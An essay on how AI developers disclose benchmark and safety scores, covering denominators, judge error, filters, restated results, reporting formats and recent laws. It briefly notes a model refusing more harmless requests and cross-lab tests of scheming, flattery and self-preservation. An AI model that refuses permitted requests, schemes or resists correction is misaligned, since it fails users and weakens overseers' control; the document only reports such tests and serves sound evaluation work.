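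The analysts' greater trust in reconciled figures may have been reasonable. A reconciliation shows what a company left out, and *Does Pro Forma Reporting Bias Analyst Forecasts?* cites research in which one-off costs were unrelated to later cash flows, while other excluded costs predicted lower cash flows. An analyst who sees that a company excluded only one-off costs has good reason to rely on the adjusted figure. Trusting the figure would be a mistake only if the analyst did so because a reconciliation was provided, without checking what it contained.

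The results of supplying missing data probably carry over best, because even an expert assessor can't know how many harmful answers the previous model gave if the developer hasn't published the number. Doctors raised a similar problem in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Researchers often summarise a diagnostic model with its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with the disease a higher risk score than a random patient without it. The doctors understood that a high AUC is good. But an AUC of 0.88 doesn't show what share of sick patients the model catches, or what share of healthy ones it clears, at the threshold a doctor would use, and some of the doctors wanted those figures.

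Unit effects should be weaker for specialists who routinely convert the figures, though the fuel experiments did not test specialists. Prominence may also matter less to them, but most people learn of their verdicts through headlines, and the results on lay investors are more relevant to those readers.

Reconciliation is the hardest remedy to apply to AI scores. A company can reconcile its own profit figure with GAAP profit because one set of rules defines GAAP profit, but AI developers have no agreed standard test to reconcile their scores with. Investors also get practice with adjusted earnings. McVay, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Toynbee (2024), in *Experience with Non-GAAP Earnings and Investors' Pricing of Exclusions*, found that investors priced the excluded items better when adjusted earnings for the company had appeared more often over the previous eight quarters. Few readers of AI scores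 get two years with the same measure. For example, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index went from version 4.0 to version 5.0.1 within 2026.

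## What should an AI developer publish beside a headline score?

Even without an agreed standard test, a developer can publish enough for outsiders to see what a score measures and why it changed. Suppose a developer reports a violation rate of 8% for its chatbot, and a year later announces that the rate for its new model is "down to 2%". Most readers will conclude that the new model breaks the rules a quarter as often.

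### From "down to 2%" to a disclosure

Both figures in this invented example are correct, and both come from asking the same 1,000 harmful requests once each. But the developer has also replaced its judge and now tests the chatbot with the safety filter on. If the developer kept the old model's answers, it can rescore them with the new judge and then pass them through the filter.

| Model | Judge | Filter | Violations | Change |
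| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | Off | 80 (8%) | |
| Old | New | Off | 50 (5%) | −30 |
| Old | New | On | 30 (3%) | −20 |
| New | New | On | 20 (2%) | −10 |

Of the 60 violations that disappeared, 30 did so because of the new judge, 20 because of the filter and only 10 because of the new model. The filter protects the chatbot's users but not a business that gets the model without it. The 30 violations that the new judge no longer counts are not an improvement, though they may have been false alarms by the old judge, which would mean the 8% was too high from the start.

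How much of the reduction is credited to the model and how much to the filter depends on which change comes first. If the new model has 35 violations without the filter, switching models first would remove 15 violations, and adding the filter would then remove another 15. The developer should therefore publish the 35 as well.

Chance could explain the remaining difference between 30 and 20 failures. From the totals alone, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. Results for individual requests could resolve the uncertainty. If the old model also failed on all 20 requests that the new one fails on, the new model fixed ten failures and introduced none, which would happen by chance only about 1 time in 500. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, it fixed 30 and introduced 20, which could easily happen by chance.

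A better announcement would be "The new chatbot broke our rules on 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 30 for the old one in the same test." A short table could follow.

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations, filter on | 30 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| – weapons | 5 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| – hacking | 8 of 250 | 3 of 250 |
| – self-harm | 7 of 250 | 3 of 250 |
| – fraud | 10 of 250 | 12 of 250 |
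| Violations, filter off | 50 of 1,000 | 35 of 1,000 |
| Requests with a violation in ten attempts, filter on | 120 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 |
| Flagged answers that people confirmed as violations | 24 of 30 | 16 of 20 |
| Violations that people found in 200 unflagged answers | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 500 | 35 of 500 |

Below the headline score, the developer would give the date, the test version, and the judge's name and prompt. It would also note that last year's 8% came from a different judge and was measured without the filter.

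An outsider can now see that the new model did no better on fraud and refuses more harmless requests. A buyer whose other supplier tested with ten attempts can compare that supplier's result with 9% instead of 2%, if both tests used the same requests and judge.

The human checks show how far to trust the judge. Reviewers confirmed violations in 16 of the new model's 20 flagged answers. They also found one violation among 200 of the 980 unflagged answers, which suggests about five among all 980. That makes about 21 violations, close to the headline figure. But one in 200 is also compatible with a rate of nearly 2.8%, so the true total could be from 17 to about 43. Checking all 980 answers would remove this uncertainty and take 49 hours at three minutes each.

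The developer should also publish the written rules that define a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish these rules from the judge, which only approximates them. Someone who has the judge's prompt but not the rules can reproduce its verdicts but can't tell which ones are wrong.

### What each addition costs

The example uses most of the designs available to a developer. The evidence for these designs is uneven. For several, it shows that the extra figures can change a conclusion, but nobody has tested whether those figures help readers of AI scores reach better conclusions.

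| What to publish | Misreading it prevents | Main cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component scores | Assuming that a good average means good results everywhere | More test cases, since each category has its own noise | Strong that averages hide differences, weak on readers |
| Denominator, attempts and judge error | Comparing rates that count different things | People have to check answers | Strong that these change scores and rankings |
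| Reconciliation with a common setup | Crediting a model with the effect of its software or filter | At least one extra run | Good for investors, none for AI |
| Old results restated under the new method | Mistaking a new method for a better model | Keeping old models or their answers | The arithmetic is clear, but nobody has tested readers |
| Stored outputs | Having to accept the developer's scoring | Privacy, and leaked test questions | Good, from researchers who rescored answers |
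| A common protocol run by a third party | Comparing setups that each developer chose for itself | Money and access before release | Own and standard setups can give very different scores |
| No aggregate | Treating an arbitrary total as a quantity | Readers get no simple ranking | Climate targets offer a precedent but no experiment |

Developers should restate old results because they often change their methods between releases. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, removed that tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning back on and averaged 25 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The extra runs only reduce noise, but reasoning can raise the score. To show how much better Opus 4.6 was, Anthropic would have had to run Opus 4.5 again with reasoning.

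If the old model is no longer available, the developer can at least mark where the test changed. Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, changes its tests from time to time and says that ratings from different periods can't be compared. Such a label takes almost no work, but it gives readers no estimate of progress between the old test and the new one.

Stored outputs help outsiders find faults that averages hide. For *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and scores slightly above zero. On a test of matching products, the two runs had used different examples because the order of the rows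 in the data had changed. In both cases, the averages alone would have shown a gap but not its cause.

Outsiders can also apply a different scoring rule to stored answers. When Berriche and colleagues counted unreadable answers on one AthenaBench task as the worst possible error instead of leaving them out, Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to zero.

But rescoring can't correct for a bad prompt or a token limit that cut the model off. Berriche and colleagues found that on five of the eight benchmarks, changing how models produced their answers affected the rankings more than changing how a program read them. On AthenaBench, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 after changes to the prompts and settings, but 0.99 after changes to how the answers were read, so publishing the original answers would have done little to correct that ranking.

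For agents, developers have to publish the steps the agent took as well as the result. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes a customer-service benchmark on which the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers found this by reading complete transcripts, because the accuracy scores did not show it.

Publishing everything creates a risk that developers will train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. A developer could instead give the full record to an outside body and publish only a sample.

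The chatbot disclosure has no overall "safety score" because there is no natural way to weigh answering a request about weapons against refusing a harmless question. The developer could still publish a total if it gave the weights and showed that its conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. If it publishes no total, journalists may calculate their own, but they will then have to defend the weights they chose.

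### Which formats already exist?

Developers can report these details in the "pipeline card" that Berriche and colleagues propose for each scored task. They proposed it after finding that they could not recover 44 of 72 setup fields from the documentation of eight benchmarks. The documentation of MMLU-CS left one of its nine fields unclear, while that of RedSage-Bench and SecBench left eight each. None of the eight benchmarks defined its stop signals, the characters that end an answer.

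The card has nine groups of fields. The last column fills them in for the invented chatbot.

| Group | What it records | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Benchmark, task, metric, version | Harmful requests, version 3, violation rate |
| Dataset | Which questions count, and where they and their labels come from | 1,000 requests, 250 in each of four categories |
| Prompt | Exact instructions and chat format | Each request as written, with the public chatbot's instructions |
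| Inference | Randomness, output limit, stop signals | Default randomness, 2,000 tokens, no stop signal |
| Extraction | The program or judge that reads the answers | Name, version and prompt of the new judge |
| Scoring | Credit rules, invalid answers, denominator | A blocked answer is not a violation, and the denominator is 1,000 |
| Aggregation | How question results combine | Every request counts equally |
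| Reliability | Choices known to affect the score | The change of judge cut the old model's count from 80 to 50 |
| Reproducibility | What to store, and what would require new runs | All answers stored, but a new prompt needs new runs |

This card describes the test. The model, the date and the results go into a separate record of each run, for which Batzner and colleagues offer a format. An Every Eval Ever record has five blocks:

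- The source block gives the origin of the result and states whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test.
- The model block names the model and the service or software that ran it.
- The configuration block holds settings such as randomness and the number of samples.
- The results block holds each score with its range, its uncertainty and a field for whether lower is better.
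- An optional file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores.

These fields matter even for well-known tests. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU because they used different evaluation programs. Both numbers can be correct, but a reader needs the configuration to know why they differ.

The format accepts incomplete records, which helped its public database grow to more than 200,000 results by May 2026 but also left many records with little detail. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often testers fill in each field, weighting the database's 31 reporting formats equally. Testers always gave the model's name and gave an identifier for the metric 77% of the time, but they gave the randomness setting and the token limit only 23% of the time each. Reuel and colleagues found a similar gap in the documentation of the benchmarks themselves, where the median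 benchmark had 10.7% of the information in their 28-field scheme.

STREAM is stricter but covers less. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Some apply only to tests with human graders or only to automated ones. The criteria fall into six groups:

- threat relevance, including which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability
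- test construction and grading, including whether anyone compared an automated judge with people
- model elicitation, including the exact version and any active safeguards
- performance, including uncertainty and the number of runs
- a human baseline, or a reason for not having one
- interpretation, including what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong

Several of these criteria would have exposed the problem with the 2%. A list of active safeguards would have included the filter, and results under alternative conditions might have included the count without it. A report that met these criteria would also reveal changes to well-known tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to use open-ended questions. It disclosed this change, which made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who knew only the test's name could have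 mistakenly compared the score with older ones.

STREAM rates only how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test could still rate well if it is fully described. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM's criteria. These reports all came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can't show whether STREAM improves reporting.

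One of NIST's two relevant drafts, AI 800-2, contains voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026. According to the Princeton comment, the reporting practices include quantifying uncertainty, considering results for individual questions alongside the aggregate, and qualifying claims. Releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice.

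The Princeton researchers want NIST to add repeated runs. A single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Two agents might each succeed on 70% of tasks, but one always fails on the same tasks while the other fails on different ones each time. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it would have to check everything the second one does.

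The other draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates that NIST intends to propose as an international standard. The templates cover datasets and models but not whole systems, so they don't cover filters that check a model's output. In the example, the 35 violations without the filter would fit the model template as it stands, but the headline figure of 20, counted with the filter, would not.

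### Who should run a shared test?

Some differences between developers' test setups are useful, even though they make scores harder to reconcile. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules and judges for all models, while the prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. Giving every model the same prompt shows which one does best with it, but testers who want to know what each model can do at its best may have to adapt the prompt to each one and record every change. A developer with special software for its model could therefore publish two scores, one with that software and one with a standard setup.

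In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, attacks, hallucination and scheming. Anthropic's covered subjects such as flattery, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse.

The hallucination results show why readers need more than a ranking. On OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. A company might prefer Claude if avoiding false statements matters more to it than getting an answer to most questions. The models had no web search in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how a product that can look things up would perform.

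The companies cautioned that they were not aiming for exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Anthropic would know how to get good results from Claude, for example, but not necessarily from o3. This could favour the company running the test, but the bias could go the other way if that company had designed its tests around weaknesses it had found in its own models. The exercise is good evidence that competitors can share tests and learn from the results, but weak evidence for ranking their models.

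An independent tester would remove some of these biases, especially if each developer could recommend settings for its own model. NIST started such a programme in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme hides its test data from models before testing and starts with models that process both images and text. Hiding the data stops models from memorising the questions, but outsiders also can't inspect them and must trust NIST to find any errors in the answer key.

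### What does the law require?

None of the main rules for advanced AI prescribes a metric that would make two developers' results comparable. The EU's AI Act comes closest by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify which ones to use.

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result should reflect the model and not a fault in the test, it should hold under real conditions, and others should be able to reproduce it. The code does not set a number of attempts or a denominator, so two developers could meet all three requirements and still publish violation rates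 that nobody can compare. Batzner and colleagues write that current tools and reports lack even the basic standardisation that reproducible risk assessments would need.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They choose the tests and can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law concerns catastrophic risk, so it would mostly not cover a chatbot's violation rate on ordinary fraud.

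New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Outsiders could eventually learn something from incident reports that they can't learn from test scores, but companies with more users will probably have more incidents, so a comparison would again need a denominator, such as the number of users.

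Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor may find that a company left out a test or misreported a result. But if auditors check each company against its own framework, passing the audits won't make the companies' scores comparable.

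### Objections

A developer that has to disclose how its test works, including the score's denominator, can still choose a new test every year. Some critics fear that developers would game any fixed metric, and according to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST warns in a recent draft that optimising a system for one benchmark may reveal little about how it performs in the real world. This is a serious objection to ranking every model by one permanent test, but a much weaker one to disclosure.

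Disclosure can also expose some gaming. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. Suppose a developer tests five versions of the chatbot, all with a true violation rate of 2%, and publishes the lowest result. By chance, the published count will average about 15 in 1,000 instead of 20. A reader could allow for this only if the developer stated how many versions it had tested.

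A stronger objection is that publishing a question about making a pathogen, or a successful answer to one, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving out such details, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the body instead of checking for themselves, but that is better than having only the developer's word. Developers who keep the questions secret should still publish the number of questions, the number of attempts and the judge's error rate, which would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

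This reporting is a greater burden for small developers. Amironesei and Dunietz expect more extensive documentation to take more staff time and possibly delay releases, although it can save work later. Some of the reporting takes little effort. A developer already knows its denominator and settings, Every Eval Ever automatically converts the output of three common evaluation programs, and STREAM includes a three-page template. Human checks and extra runs are more expensive, and NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

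The amount of evidence a developer should publish could depend on its claim. A small developer that reports "20 violations in 1,000 requests" needs to describe the test. If it also claims that its model is safer than a rival's, it should test the rival under the same conditions. It can avoid this extra testing by leaving out the comparison.

Standards may also come too early, while researchers are still learning how to test these systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) argues that uses of AI vary so much that organisations need assessments customised to their goals. A hospital and a software company shouldn't have to use the same test, but they can describe their tests in the same format.

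The objection is stronger for complex systems. NIST left whole systems out of its documentation templates because it considers the practices for them less mature. But waiting also has drawbacks, since Batzner and colleagues already have to translate between 31 reporting formats. They number the versions of their own format so that they can add fields for new kinds of test without rewriting old records. Once a record is in the database, nobody changes it, and corrections go into separate notices. A developer that revises an old score could likewise publish the change in a separate notice and keep the original figure visible.

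Finally, many people will never read these details, so Reuel and colleagues show a plain-language summary by default, with the technical fields one step away. If a record lacks the prompt settings, for example, readers see in the summary that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The policy specialists the researchers interviewed had asked for clear takeaways, and feedback on the design was generally positive, but they have not yet systematically tested whether people understand it.

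Some readers see only the headline, so the comparison has to be there. A developer could replace "down to 2%" with "20 of 1,000, compared with 30 for the old model in the same test", which still fits in one sentence and no longer encourages readers to compare the result with last year's 8%. The detailed record can still help these readers indirectly, if a journalist or a rival finds a mistake in it and reports it. More detail could also give raters more to disagree about, as it may have done with sustainability ratings, which is a reason for developers to fill in the same fields instead of each choosing its own.
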